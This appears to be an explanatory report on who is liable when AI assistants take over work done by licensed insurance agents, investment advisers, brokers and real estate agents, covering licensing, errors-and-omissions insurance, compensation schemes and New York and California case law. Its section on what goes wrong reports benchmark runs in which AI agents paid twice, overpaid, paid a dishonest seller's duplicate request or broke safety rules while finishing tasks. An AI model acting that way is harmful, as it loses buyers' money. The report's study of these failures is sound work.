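# Who Is Liable When AI Assistants Replace Licensed Agents, Brokers and Advisers in Major Purchases

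## What a licensed agent, broker or adviser owes a buyer

People who buy insurance, investments, a mortgage or a home usually deal with a professional, a person or firm that must hold a state or national licence to sell, arrange or advise on these things. The professional owes the buyer legal duties, and a breach can lead to a lawsuit or the loss of the licence. General and specialised AI assistants now do parts of the same work by answering questions and giving recommendations, some under a licensed firm and some not. If an assistant's mistake loses the buyer money, the buyer's position depends on which protections came with the advice, and those protections developed around human professionals.

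Suppose a woman in the United States buys a house near a river and tells a licensed insurance agent that she wants flood cover. The agent sells her a standard homeowner's policy, which excludes floods, and neither of them notices the exclusion. Two years later the river does $150,000 of damage and the insurer correctly refuses to pay. The agent is licensed and owes her a legal duty. A firm is usually liable for the agent's work, an insurance policy often covers the agent's mistakes, and a public fund occasionally compensates buyers. How much of the $150,000 she gets back depends more than most buyers would guess on her state and the agent's occupation.

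### The licence

US states license insurance agents and brokers (the statutes call both "producers") under fairly uniform standards. These cover education before licensing, an exam, a background check, appointment by an insurer and continuing education, according to the Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog. Producers must renew their licenses every one to four years, and most individuals must first complete continuing education, according to *State requirements* from NIPR, the national registry that handles the paperwork. The NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, runs shared databases of disciplinary actions. Its licensing task force still has to "encourage accurate and timely reporting" to them, which suggests that some states report late or incompletely.

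A licence keeps some unsuitable people out of a trade and gives the regulator something to take away, but it does not itself compensate a buyer for a loss. A regulator's authority also tends to be limited to its own trade. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokerages, suspends brokers who fail to pay arbitration awards to customers. However, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-06* (2026) acknowledges that a suspended broker can keep working with the public as an insurance broker or investment adviser. Lawyers for investors have complained about this for years. PIABA's *Proposed Rule Making Regarding Errors and Omissions Insurance* (2026), a letter from their bar association, supports a Washington State proposal that would make it an unethical practice for an investment adviser to leave a judgment or award unpaid.

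### The duty

An insurance agent owes the buyer rather little. In many states the agent must use reasonable care to obtain the cover the customer asked for, but need not suggest cover the customer never mentioned, unless the two had some special relationship, such as long reliance on the agent's advice. The woman by the river asked for flood cover, so she has a claim. Had she asked only for "good insurance on the house", she might well have none. (Proving the claim is a separate matter, with its own difficulties.)

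Under federal law, an investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to act loyally and carefully in the client's interest for as long as the relationship lasts. A broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers and for itself, has a lighter obligation. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest, it must act in a retail customer's best interest when it makes a recommendation, but it generally has no duty to monitor the account afterwards.

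Neither federal rule gives the customer a right to sue for damages. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979) the Supreme Court held that a client can use the Investment Advisers Act to cancel an adviser's contract and recover the fees, but not the investment losses. Customers who want the losses back rely on state-law claims such as negligence or breach of fiduciary duty, and those with brokerage accounts usually bring them in FINRA arbitration.

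| Profession | Who licenses them in the US | For whom they act | Duty to the buyer | Is errors-and-omissions insurance compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance agents and brokers | State insurance department | Agents usually for the insurer, brokers usually for the buyer | Reasonable care in obtaining the cover requested | Only in Rhode Island: $250,000 a claim, $500,000 a year |
| Investment advisers | SEC for larger firms, the state for smaller ones | The client | Fiduciary duty | No federal rule; $1 million for state-regulated firms in Oregon and Oklahoma, and for some in Vermont |
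| Broker-dealers | SEC, FINRA and the states | The customer when filling an order, themselves when selling their own holdings | Best interest at the time of a recommendation | No |
| Mortgage loan originators | State regulator; bank employees register federally instead | A lender or a mortgage broker | No steering towards a loan that pays the originator more; some states make mortgage brokers fiduciaries | No federal rule; states require a bond, minimum net worth or payment into a state fund |
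| Real estate brokers | State real estate commission | The seller, or a buyer who has engaged them | Fiduciary duty, or a statutory version of it, to their own client | In more than a dozen states, with minimums such as $100,000 or $300,000 a year |

An agent who shows a buyer a house may owe that buyer very little. Under the California Department of Real Estate's *Implementation of AB 2992 (2024) Regarding Buyer-Broker Representation Agreements*, a seller's agent who acts solely for the seller does not become the buyer's agent by showing the property, at an open house or anywhere else. A buyer who wants their own broker must sign a written agreement with one before making an offer. The regulation presumes that the broker can get that signature before the first showing, and a live or recorded video tour counts as a showing.

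### The firm and its insurance

Most professionals work under a firm that must supervise them and answers for their mistakes, so the buyer has a second and usually richer party to claim against. Under UK rules, a financial firm is responsible for the conduct of all its employees, including self-employed ones, and of its appointed representatives, the outside sellers who trade under its authorisation. US law reaches similar results by requiring real estate salespeople to work under a broker and securities salespeople under a brokerage. A sole practitioner's firm may give the buyer little extra protection. The Oregon Division of Financial Regulation requires every individual investment adviser to be attached to an adviser firm, but the individual may own and control that firm. In that case, suing the firm adds only whatever capital it holds to what the buyer could recover from the adviser.

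Errors-and-omissions insurance, called professional indemnity insurance in the UK, matters most in those cases. It covers a professional's liability when their mistake or oversight causes a client a loss.

Few US states require insurance agents to buy errors and omissions insurance. Rhode Island does, and its statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Errors and omissions insurance required of resident insurance producers*, allows the state to suspend or revoke the licence of anyone who lets the policy lapse. It exempts direct employees of insurance companies. Aceable's *What is E&O Insurance for Insurance Agents?*, a guide from a company that sells licensing courses, calls Rhode Island the "standout exception" and says a producer could hold a licence without cover in the other 49 states. Few do, it says, because almost no insurer will appoint an agent who lacks a policy. So the woman by the river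 can probably find an insured agent to sue wherever she lives. But Rhode Island law requires a policy big enough for her $150,000, while elsewhere she depends on a contract between the agent and an insurer, in which she has no say.

Federal law does not require investment advisers to carry errors and omissions insurance, according to InvestmentNews' *Wealth managers extol the importance of E&O insurance* (2025). Oregon began requiring advisers based in the state to carry $1 million of cover in July 2018, and Oklahoma followed in November 2020, according to SLCG Economic Consulting. Oklahoma's $1 million requirement applies per claim, and registered advisers must attest every year that their policy is still in place, according to the Oklahoma Department of Securities' *Errors and Omissions Coverage* page.

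Vermont joined them in 2026. The Vermont Department of Financial Regulation's *Vermont Securities Regulations* (2026) requires advisers who are registered and based in the state to carry at least $1 million of aggregate insurance cover if they hold client money or can trade it at their own discretion. The rule does not apply to advisers who only make recommendations and leave clients to place the orders. During the rulemaking, one commenter, Alec Long, objected that investors can already choose an insured firm, that the cost would fall hardest on small firms, and that insurance would attract frivolous suits. He wanted firms to have to disclose whether they were insured instead. The department kept its rule, partly because its survey had found that Vermont advisers already commonly carry the insurance. The regulations took effect on 10 April, according to Orrick's *Vermont issues consumer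 privacy compliance guidance under newly effective securities regulations* (2026), a law firm's bulletin.

The serious objection to such mandates is that they could drive advisers out of a state and leave people with less advice. PIABA's letter cites a 2025 law review article by Adam Gana and Benjamin Edwards, who found no material effect on the number of advisers in Oregon or Oklahoma. PIABA is not neutral, since its members earn their living from claims against advisers, and two states are a small sample. Still, the finding is consistent with Vermont's survey, because a mandate changes little for firms that already have insurance. The Washington Department of Financial Institutions (2026) has included a similar requirement in its proposed rules, which it first circulated as a draft for comment.

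Brokerages are not required to carry errors-and-omissions insurance. FINRA considered requiring it but concluded in 2014 that it had no power to do so, although many small brokerages then had to hold only $100,000 or less in net capital (Insurance Journal, 2014). Five years later, state regulators surveyed 64 brokerages and found that 23% had no such insurance, according to InvestmentNews' *State regulators encourage brokerages to use insurance to fund arbitration losses* (2019). FINRA raised the question again in a 2026 notice, and the comment period closed on 1 May.

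TechInsurance, which sells errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, counts more than a dozen states that require real estate licensees to carry it. Another vendor's list, Pearl Insurance's *Which States Require Real Estate Professionals to Carry E&O Insurance?*, gives minimums of $100,000 a year in Iowa and Mississippi and $300,000 in Colorado and Nebraska, and shows no requirement in Texas, Virginia and Washington. The Nebraska Real Estate Commission offers licensees a group policy, so small brokers can meet a mandate without having to find their own insurer. A minimum of $100,000 a year for all of a broker's clients together is small compared with the price of a house.

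In the UK and the EU, by contrast, an intermediary must have cover, or an equivalent guarantee, before doing business. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets the terms in its *MIPRU 3 Professional indemnity insurance*. A firm that sells or arranges insurance needs at least €1,300,380 for a single claim and, for the year, the higher of €1,924,560 and 10% of its annual income, up to £30 million. Most mortgage advisers and arrangers need €460,000 a claim and €750,000 a year. The policy must cover legal defence costs, ombudsman awards and court judgments. The FCA also caps the excess (the part of each claim that the firm pays itself) unless the firm holds extra capital. Large groups can instead use a guarantee from an affiliated firm with more than £10 million of net tangible assets. A separate FCA chapter requires firms that give personal investment advice to have cover for the acts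 and omissions of anyone who acts on their behalf.

The EU has since raised its own minimum professional indemnity cover for insurance intermediaries to €1,564,610 a claim and €2,315,610 a year, in a regulation available on EUR-Lex. Ireland applies the same minimums to investment intermediaries and also requires mortgage intermediaries to hold cover, under the Central Bank of Ireland's *Guidance for Retail Intermediaries on the requirement to hold Professional Indemnity Insurance*.

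### When the professional cannot pay

A buyer with a good claim can still end up with nothing. FINRA publishes the best US figures on how often that happens. In 2024 arbitrators awarded damages to customers in 61 cases, and 15 of the awards went unpaid. The unpaid share was larger by value, at $22 million of $59 million, though a single $13.5 million award made up most of the unpaid amount. FINRA's rounded yearly totals for 2020 to 2024 add up to about $80 million unpaid out of $320 million, or a quarter.

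FINRA points out that the 15 cases were only 1% of the customer cases that closed that year, since about 70% settle. That share may understate the problem, because a customer who knows that a small firm has little money and no insurance has good reason to accept a low offer, and the case then counts as settled. The federally created Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which returns customers' cash and securities when a brokerage fails, does not cover awards for bad advice.

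Many states run recovery funds for victims of real estate licensees, but these rarely cover careless mistakes. California's fund pays on court judgments for intentional fraud or misuse of money held in trust, after the victim has tried and failed to collect, so it doesn't cover a buyer whose broker carelessly gave wrong advice. Vermont has a restitution fund for victims of securities violations. Calls for a national pool to cover unpaid brokerage awards go back years, but opponents say it would make honest firms pay for dishonest ones.

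A British buyer can also turn to two bodies, but only over firms that the financial regulators authorise. The Financial Ombudsman Service decides complaints free for consumers, and a firm must comply with a decision that the consumer accepts. For conduct since April 2019 it can award up to £455,000, a limit in force since 1 April 2026. If the firm has failed, the buyer can claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS). FSCS's *What we cover* gives its limits as £85,000 per person and firm for bad investment, mortgage or pension advice, and 90% of a claim over most general insurance that a broker arranged, or 100% where the insurance is compulsory. If the house by the river were in England and the broker's firm had failed, a valid £120,000 claim would bring in £108,000. An investor with a £300,000 claim against a failed adviser would get only £85,000, unless the adviser's indemnity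 policy still paid.

In 2025/26 the FSCS resolved close to 12,000 claims over advice and investments. Since 6 April 2026 it has also covered unsuitable "targeted support", a new service in which a firm makes suggestions suited to a group of similar customers, without full individual advice. Only firms with a specific FCA permission may offer it. None of this applies to estate agents. The UK does not license them, although they must join an approved redress scheme.

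### What counts as a liability gap

A liability gap is a loss that a comparable human professional would be liable for, but that nobody is liable for when AI does the work. The comparison has to reflect how the law actually treats human professionals, including the limited duties and missing insurance described above.

Suppose the woman by the river asks an AI assistant whether a standard homeowner's policy covers floods, is wrongly told yes, and buys the policy from the insurer's website. An insurance agent who gave the same answer would very likely be liable to her. If no court would hold the company behind the assistant, or anyone else, liable, her $150,000 loss falls into a liability gap. If she had asked the assistant only for "good insurance on the house", there might be no gap, because in many states a human agent would not be liable to her either.

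A broker who loses an arbitration and then goes bankrupt has been held liable, but the customer cannot collect the award. A buyer who used AI could be better placed to collect. If a court did hold a large technology company liable for its assistant's mistake, the company would be far more likely to be able to pay than a one-person advisory firm with no insurance.

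## What AI assistants now do in insurance, investment and home purchases

To buy her policy, the woman by the river would find the options, get a recommendation, get a quote, fill in an application and pay. A licensed agent can handle most of these steps for her, and the agent's firm is then responsible for the work. AI products now perform each of the five steps for some kind of purchase, but few perform all of them. Which company holds a licence, if any does, varies by product.

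### From finding to paying

AI does the most at the start of a purchase. More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT financial questions, iAfrica reported. In May 2026, OpenAI began letting US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan link their accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions. ChatGPT can then draw on their balances, investments and debts when discussing how to prepare for buying a house. The access is read-only, according to Quartz (2026), so ChatGPT cannot move the money. OpenAI says the feature does not replace professional advice, according to Windows Report's *ChatGPT Just Got a Personal Finance Upgrade*.

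An assistant needs an insurer's prices to give a quote. Since 9 February 2026, OpenAI has let insurance companies offer their own apps inside ChatGPT, and Carrier Management, a trade magazine, described the first few. Experian's app asks for a ZIP code and returns a local estimate for car insurance. A buyer who wants a bindable quote, a price at which the insurer will issue the policy, has to continue on Experian's site. The app from Tuio, a Spanish home insurer, drafts a non-binding outline of a policy and sends the buyer to Tuio for the policy itself. Insurify's app compares car insurers using details such as the driver's age, vehicle, credit and driving history, and the buyer completes the purchase on Insurify's site.

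Liberty Mutual became the first major US insurer to give quotes inside ChatGPT, through a car insurance app that began with seven states. According to Recamara (2026), in *Liberty Mutual becomes first major US carrier to offer insurance quotes*, the prices come from the company's own rating engine, which calculates premiums from customers' details, rather than from the language model. This prevents the model from making up a plausible price that no insurer would honour. But the chat still collects the details, and Recamara points out that a misread answer could produce a quote for the wrong risk. For example, if the chat records a car parked on the street as garaged, the engine will base the premium on the wrong parking location.

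Fewer products handle the application. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *$15 billion of the insurance industry is at risk from AI* that Next Insurance, owned by the reinsurer Munich Re, has a chatbot on its site that sells business policies and puts them in force without a human agent. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI has said future versions of ChatGPT will submit credit card applications.

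Payment has changed fastest. OpenAI trained its first ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking, a spokesperson told Sherwood News. Its newer agents, Dots, can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended Dots from the $100-a-month plan to the $20 plan on 2 December 2026. US subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet. The everyday examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are mostly small, such as a refund on a television. The nearest to a major purchase is watching several websites for apartments that fit a budget.

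### The five arrangements

An error has different consequences depending on who holds a licence when it happens. The products fall into five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Example | What the AI does | Who holds a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professional using AI | "Mae", an AI representative for HomeServices of America's brokerage sites | Talks to buyers and sellers, briefs the human agents | The brokerage and its agents |
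| A licensed automated adviser | PortfolioPilot for investments, Next Insurance's chatbot for business cover | Recommends; Next's also sells | The firm that runs the software |
| A licensed seller's app inside a general assistant | Insurify, Experian, Tuio and Liberty Mutual in ChatGPT | Finds options, compares, estimates or quotes | The seller behind the app |
| An unlicensed assistant giving advice | ChatGPT, with or without linked accounts | Finds options, recommends | Nobody |
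| The buyer's own AI agent making the purchase | Dots | Potentially every step, including payment | Nobody on the buyer's side, though the seller may |

When a professional uses AI, the buyer still has a licensed person or firm to deal with. Mae speaks with visitors and can tell the firm's human agents what a buyer is looking for. Williams (2026), in *AI Pulse*, reports that the chief executive of HomeServices does not expect Mae to replace the agents, because customers want emotional guidance during a sale. With a licensed automated adviser, the firm holds the registration and its software advises the customer directly, without a human professional in between.

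Apps inside a general assistant are harder to classify, because the licensed seller and the assistant's unlicensed provider share one conversation. Insurify holds insurance agent licences in all 50 states and Washington, DC. A buyer could compare prices in its app and then ask ChatGPT, in the same chat, whether a policy covers floods. The answer might come from Insurify's material or from the general model, and the buyer may be unable to tell which. Tuio, in its app description, invites users to ask the assistant to explain specific clauses. Recamara notes that regulators have yet to test how an insurer meets its disclosure and complaints duties when another company runs the interface the customer uses.

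An assistant that isn't part of a seller's app falls in the unlicensed arrangement whenever it recommends something. In Britain, the regulator first considers what a tool is for. General-purpose chatbots are unregulated, but a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably need authorisation, according to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. A buyer's own AI agent can also act for its owner, such as by paying for a policy or trading shares. If it deals with a licensed seller, the seller's duties remain, but nobody with a licence is advising the buyer.

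### How many buyers rely on them

JD Power's *AI Begins to Wield Significant Influence on Consumers’ Auto and Home Insurance* (2026) reports that 29% of US auto and home insurance customers have used AI to research cover, manage their account, check their cover before a claim or shop for a policy. Among those who researched cover with AI, 37% changed their policy because of what they learned, and 42% of those who shopped with it bought a policy as a result. JD Power collected 8,352 customer evaluations in June and July 2026, covering 24 insurance brands and eight outside AI tools.

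The 29% figure needs some care because JD Power also reports that 70% of customers have not used AI to service their accounts, which implies that at least 30% have used it for some purpose. The 37% and 42% figures do not measure reliance on unlicensed advice. Customers used insurers' own tools for research about as often as outside ones (34% against 33%), and a customer who changes a policy after talking to an insurer's chatbot can complain to a licensed company.

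According to JD Power's *Signals Intelligence for Personal Lines Insurance* (2026), which previewed the study, 19% of customers who researched insurance with AI followed its guidance exactly, 49% followed some of it, and 26% considered it but decided differently.

British buyers behave similarly. For the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, the polling firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 adults with a bank account online in April 2026, using quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region and other characteristics. Of the consumers who had shopped for or used a financial product in the past year, 17% (about 630 people) had used AI to help. Most of them asked it to summarise or explain, and 58% asked it to suggest what they should do. For each of six kinds of product, at most a quarter simply followed the suggestion, while 62% to 80% compared it with other information.

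That habit of checking gives buyers some protection, but fewer understand what happens if the check fails. About 26% of all respondents thought tools like ChatGPT gave reliable financial information or advice, compared with 57% of those who had used AI for their finances. When the FCA asked what they could do if investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool went wrong, only 40% knew that they had no formal route to redress. People who already used AI for personal finance are the most exposed to such losses, yet 41% of them wrongly believed that they could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service or had a right to have a complaint considered, roughly double the 21% for all respondents.

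A smaller FCA survey, of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments, gave a similar result in July 2026. Of these, 44% thought AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% expected compensation from the ombudsman or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme if it went wrong.

Buyers are more cautious about letting AI act than about letting it assist them. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the FCA, reports that 36% of consumers would use AI that assists them, 30% would use AI that acts with their permission and 20% would use AI that acts on its own. Even 20% is a large share for a kind of product that hardly existed two years ago. In the US and Canada, more than 10 million people set up Meta's AI agent Muse within six weeks of its launch, and shopping was its most common use.

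### What goes wrong

An AI assistant could fail the woman insuring a house by the river in five ways. It could give her false information, such as that a standard homeowner's policy covers floods. It could fail to ask a necessary question, such as where the house is, so she never learns about flood cover. It could make an unsuitable recommendation, such as the standard policy after she has mentioned the river. It could give her a biased ranking, with the insurer that pays the assistant's provider the most at the top. An AI agent could also take a wrong action, such as buying the wrong policy or paying twice for the right one.

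Human professionals make all of these errors too. A buyer would want to know how often AI makes them when advising on insurance, investments or home purchases, but the best recent measurements come from related kinds of work.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 76 financial research questions, which they could buy live data to answer. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 43 of the 76, or 57%. Its failure rate probably overstates how often an ordinary buyer would get a false answer, because the questions covered matters like cryptocurrency yields and prediction markets, and an answer could fail while being largely right (Fable averaged 74 points out of 100). One question resembled those buyers ask, in that it contained a mistaken assumption. It asked why the odds of a Federal Reserve rate cut had jumped that day, when the movement was really toward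 a rate rise. GPT-6 Astra noticed the mistake, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did not check that it had the right market and scored zero. A homeowner who asks which flood deductible to choose, when the policy doesn't cover floods, is also relying on the assistant to notice the mistake.

Buyers can also get wrong information from professionals who use AI. Williams describes a Canadian real estate agent who used AI to add several windows to the outside of a house in a listing photo and later apologised publicly.

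Questions that an assistant fails to ask the buyer are harder to count, because benchmarks that grade finished answers don't check for them. The FCA's figures suggest that the risk of missed questions is large. Only 20% of those who used AI to shop for a financial product had uploaded personal documents and 9% had given it continuing access to their data, so most assistants had little information beyond what the buyer typed. Many buyers won't know what to mention. In JD Power's *Auto Insurers Struggle to Maintain Seamless Interactions Across Channels* (2026), only 58% of US car insurance customers said that they fully understood their cover.

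The evidence on unsuitable recommendations is mostly anecdotal. Ryan Serhant, who owns a New York brokerage, said that a $50 million home sale nearly collapsed because both sides had consulted ChatGPT, which told the buyer that the price was too high and the seller that it was too low. Serhant blamed the way each of them had framed the question. His business competes with AI advice, so he has an interest in telling this story, but the mechanism is believable: someone who asks "am I overpaying?" has already hinted at the answer. Two human agents might have disagreed just as sharply, but each would have been working openly for one side, whereas both parties thought ChatGPT's opinion was neutral.

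Nobody has a good estimate of how often AI assistants give biased rankings in these purchases. Mills warns that whoever controls the AI through which people shop may influence which products they see and in what order. In the larger FCA survey, 63% of respondents were highly concerned that AI would recommend what benefits companies rather than them. Some apps already have a milder form of this bias by design. Experian's estimates come from its own network of insurers, so a cheaper insurer outside the network cannot appear, even if the ranking is unbiased. A human broker who works with a limited panel of insurers has the same limitation.

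The best data are on wrong actions. Chen and colleagues also gave each model 80 payment tasks with a small budget and simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Of 960 runs, 175 failed, or 18%. The main failure was paying twice in 55 runs and paying above the listed price in another 55. Results varied widely by model. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks. When a seller asked for a second payment for something already bought, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine times. Each model tried each task only once, the sums were tiny, and the researchers' company operates the gateway the models ran through, but differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance. A buyer may not know which model is making the payments. Forlini reports that Dots sends different tasks to different models to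 save computing power.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on a broader range of errands. The models made 84,600 attempts at 100 tasks modelled on more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants, and the best model passed 62.5%. To pass, an attempt had to meet every criterion, including some that matter little to a buyer. In one task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right restaurant, but 518 failed only because they did not name the files they had used.

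Other failures would cost money. An earlier version of the test, with 53,100 runs, recorded safety failures in 2,589 of the 26,151 runs that otherwise got the task right, or about one in ten, according to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026). In one group of tasks, the AI agents recommended paying a duplicate or incorrect invoice 40.3% of the time, according to 張's *日常生活成AI最大考驗* (2026).

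As a safeguard against this, OpenAI requires the user to approve each purchase through ChatGPT Wallet. The user checks the item, total and card, then confirms with a face scan or fingerprint, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI把主动型个人助理Dots推向ChatGPT Plus用户* (2026). A buyer who reads the screen should catch an inflated price and many duplicate payments. The woman by the river would probably still approve her policy, because the item and price would look right and the flood exclusion is in the policy wording.

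## Errors-and-omissions claims when a licensed professional gets it wrong, with or without AI

A buyer who loses money through a professional's mistake usually sues for negligence. Lawyers call this an errors-and-omissions claim, because a professional who has errors-and-omissions insurance passes the claim to that insurer. To win, the buyer has to prove that the professional owed them a duty of care and breached it by taking less care than a competent member of the trade would, that the breach caused a loss, and how large the loss was.

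### A house insured for too little

Suppose a man in New York owns a house that would cost $500,000 to rebuild. He insures it for $300,000 on a licensed insurance agent's advice. Three years later it burns down, and the insurer pays the full $300,000.

The damages are easy to calculate. With enough cover he would have received $500,000, so he is $200,000 short. If the extra cover would have added $600 a year to his premium, he saved $1,800 over the three years, and his loss is $198,200. The deductible doesn't affect the calculation because he would have paid it under either policy.

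A smaller fire could cost him money too. Some policies have a coinsurance clause, which cuts the payout when the owner has insured the property for less than a set share of its value. Under an 80% clause, he would have needed $400,000 of cover. He bought three-quarters of that, so the insurer would pay $75,000 towards $100,000 of damage from a kitchen fire, before subtracting the deductible.

He must also show that the bad advice caused the loss, meaning that he would have bought the larger policy if the agent had recommended it. If he had told the agent that he couldn't afford a higher premium, better advice would have changed nothing. A jury would probably believe him here, since $600 a year is a small price for $200,000 of protection.

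### When an insurance agent has to give advice

A harder question is whether the agent had any duty to get the amount right. The usual rule, that an agent need not suggest cover the client never requested, comes from *Murphy v. Kuhn* (1997), decided by New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals. Thomas Murphy's golf business had bought insurance through the same agency since 1973, and one of its agents, Donald Kuhn, had handled his personal insurance since 1977. In 1991 Murphy's son had a car accident in Florida that killed one person and seriously injured several others. The car was on the golf course's commercial policy because another insurer had threatened to cancel Murphy's own car policy over his children's driving records. The commercial policy paid at most $500,000 per accident. Murphy said he had to pay a further $194,429.50, plus $7,500 in lawyers' fees, and sued Kuhn for never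 suggesting more cover.

Murphy lost without a trial because he had never asked about the limit. He hadn't met with Kuhn to discuss the golf course's insurance for about 12 years.

The judges reasoned that customers know their own assets better than an agent does, and that agents are not "personal financial counselors and risk managers". They also feared a flood of lawsuits. The argument about knowledge fits Kuhn's case, since he could hardly have known how much Murphy stood to lose in a lawsuit. It is weaker for the burnt house, because a homeowner has no particular reason to know what builders charge, while an agent who insures houses every week probably has some idea.

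Courts in other states had already made exceptions for special relationships, and the Murphy judges listed three situations in which an agent might have to advise. In the first, the agent receives a fee for advice on top of the premium. In the second, the client and agent discuss a question of cover and the client relies on the agent's expertise. In the third, they have dealt with each other for so long, and in such a way, that a reasonable agent would realise the client was relying on their advice. The judges declined to decide when the exception would apply in New York, but said that Murphy's case did not qualify.

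In *Voss v. Netherlands Insurance* (2014), the same court treated all three situations as possible grounds for a duty to advise, in a passage reproduced in New York Appellate Digest's *Question of Fact Whether a “Special Relationship” Had Developed* (2014). Deborah Voss owned two businesses. In 2004 a broker's representative took her sales figures and recommended $75,000 of business interruption cover, which replaces income while a business is closed. When she asked whether that was enough, he assured her that it was, according to *Special Relationship Existed Between Insurance Broker and Insured for Business Interruption Coverage* (2014), a bulletin from the law firm Hinshaw. He also said the broker would revisit the amount as her businesses grew.

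In 2006 she moved to a larger operation in a new building and renewed the policy with the same $75,000 limit. Two roof leaks in 2007 temporarily closed her businesses. At the next renewal, the limit fell to $30,000. When she questioned the cut, a new representative promised to look into it but never got back to her. The roof failed again in 2008.

The lower courts dismissed her claim against the broker, but the Court of Appeals revived it by four votes to three. Hinshaw's title overstates the result, because the majority left the question of whether a special relationship existed for trial and stressed that "special relationships in the insurance brokerage context are the exception, not the norm". Voss would also have to prove causation, since the jury could blame her own failure to buy more cover or the insurer's delay in paying.

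Smith, dissenting in *Voss v. Netherlands Insurance*, thought any special relationship had ended before the roof first leaked. He reasoned that by then Voss had asked for a fresh review and received none, so she was not relying on anyone's advice. Nor did a free promise to give advice later bind the broker. He also argued that agents earn modest commissions, and that letting disappointed clients sue them could turn each one into "a kind of backup insurer". But he accepted that if the broker had given her careless advice in 2004 and it had caused a loss, she might well have had a claim. The owner of the burnt house alleges that careless advice caused his loss, so his case could have reached a jury even under the dissenters' view.

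A client who proves a special relationship with a broker can still lose at trial. A shore club whose insurance covered only about half of its $2 million storm loss persuaded a trial judge that its broker had a heightened duty to advise it. The jury still found for the broker, although the New York Appellate Division later ordered a new trial.

The man's prospects in New York therefore depend on what he and the agent said to each other:

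| What happened when he bought the policy | Is the agent liable? | What he could recover |
|---|---|---|
| He asked for $500,000 of cover and the agent carelessly placed $300,000 | Yes, for failing to obtain the cover he requested | $198,200, less any share of the blame for not reading the policy |
| He asked for $300,000 and the agent placed it without comment | No | Nothing |
| He asked the agent to make sure he was "covered", and the agent renewed his old $300,000 policy | Probably not, because the request was too general | Probably nothing |
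| The agent asked about the house, carelessly calculated $300,000 and assured him it was enough | Quite possibly, if a jury finds that he relied on the agent's expertise | $198,200 |
| $300,000 was enough when the agent recommended it, but building costs then rose | Usually not, though a promise to review the amount every year could change that | Usually nothing |

The row about being "covered" reflects *Hoffend & Sons v. Rose & Kiernan* (2006). A company sued its broker over a gap in its coverage of foreign projects, although the broker had written that the policy would cover only projects in the United States. The New York Court of Appeals found the owner's recollection "that we are covered" too vague to count as a specific request.

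### Clients who did not read the policy

The agent will also argue that the man should have read his policy, which plainly showed the $300,000 limit. For years several New York appeal courts accepted this as a complete defence because they presumed that a client who had received a policy had read and understood it. The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, rejected that approach in *American Bldg. Supply Corp. v Petrocelli Group, Inc* (2012).

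American Building Supply stored materials at premises in the Bronx that only its employees entered. It claimed to have asked its broker for liability cover in case an employee got hurt. The broker renewed a policy that excluded injuries to employees, and neither the broker nor the client read it. An employee was then injured at work, and the insurer refused to pay.

The majority held that failing to read the policy could reduce the client's damages but not bar the claim. Clients are entitled to rely on a broker's expertise. The owner of the burnt house requested $500,000 of coverage, but the agent placed only $300,000. If a jury put 20% of the blame on the owner for failing to notice, he would recover $158,560.

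Two judges dissented, citing a nearly century-old rule that people who accept an insurance contract are presumed to know what is in it. Without that rule, they warned, clients could wait until after a loss and then claim to have asked for the missing cover, leaving the jury with one person's word against another's. The majority had partly answered this by saying that the case would have been harder if it had rested on the client's word alone, but that a policy excluding employees made little sense for a building nobody else entered.

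Two years later, in Voss, the court called it "wholly irrelevant" that the client knew her limits. The E&O Report's *The Meaning and Impact of the Recent Court of Appeals' Voss Decision* (2014), by a law firm that defends insurance agents, finds this hard to reconcile with the earlier ruling. The two are easier to reconcile than the article suggests. A client who asked for employee cover could have found the exclusion by reading the policy. Voss had read hers, but she could not tell from the $75,000 limit whether it was enough, and she was relying on the broker to know that. Likewise, a homeowner cannot learn the cost of rebuilding his house from the $300,000 limit on his policy.

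### A property broker's duty to look

California real estate law requires more of the professional. A seller's broker must inspect the house and tell the buyer about problems, even though the buyer is not the broker's client.

That duty comes from the California Court of Appeal's *Easton v. Strassburger* (1984). Leticia Easton bought a house on an acre for $170,000 in 1976. Part of the property stood on badly compacted fill, and soon after the purchase, landslides destroyed part of the driveway and cracked the walls. Experts valued the damaged property at as little as $20,000, and repair estimates ran as high as $213,000.

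The sellers had been through two earlier landslides and told nobody. Their broker, Valley Realty, did not know about the slides, but its agents had seen netting on a slope and an uneven floor in the guest house. One agent testified that uneven floors were a sign of soil problems. The agents did not ask for a soil test or warn Easton.

The court held that a seller's broker must make a "reasonably competent and diligent inspection" of a home and disclose anything important that such an inspection would reveal. It rejected Valley's argument that a broker has to disclose only the defects it knows about, because that rule would reward brokers for not looking. It also rejected Valley's complaint that no expert had testified about the standard of care.

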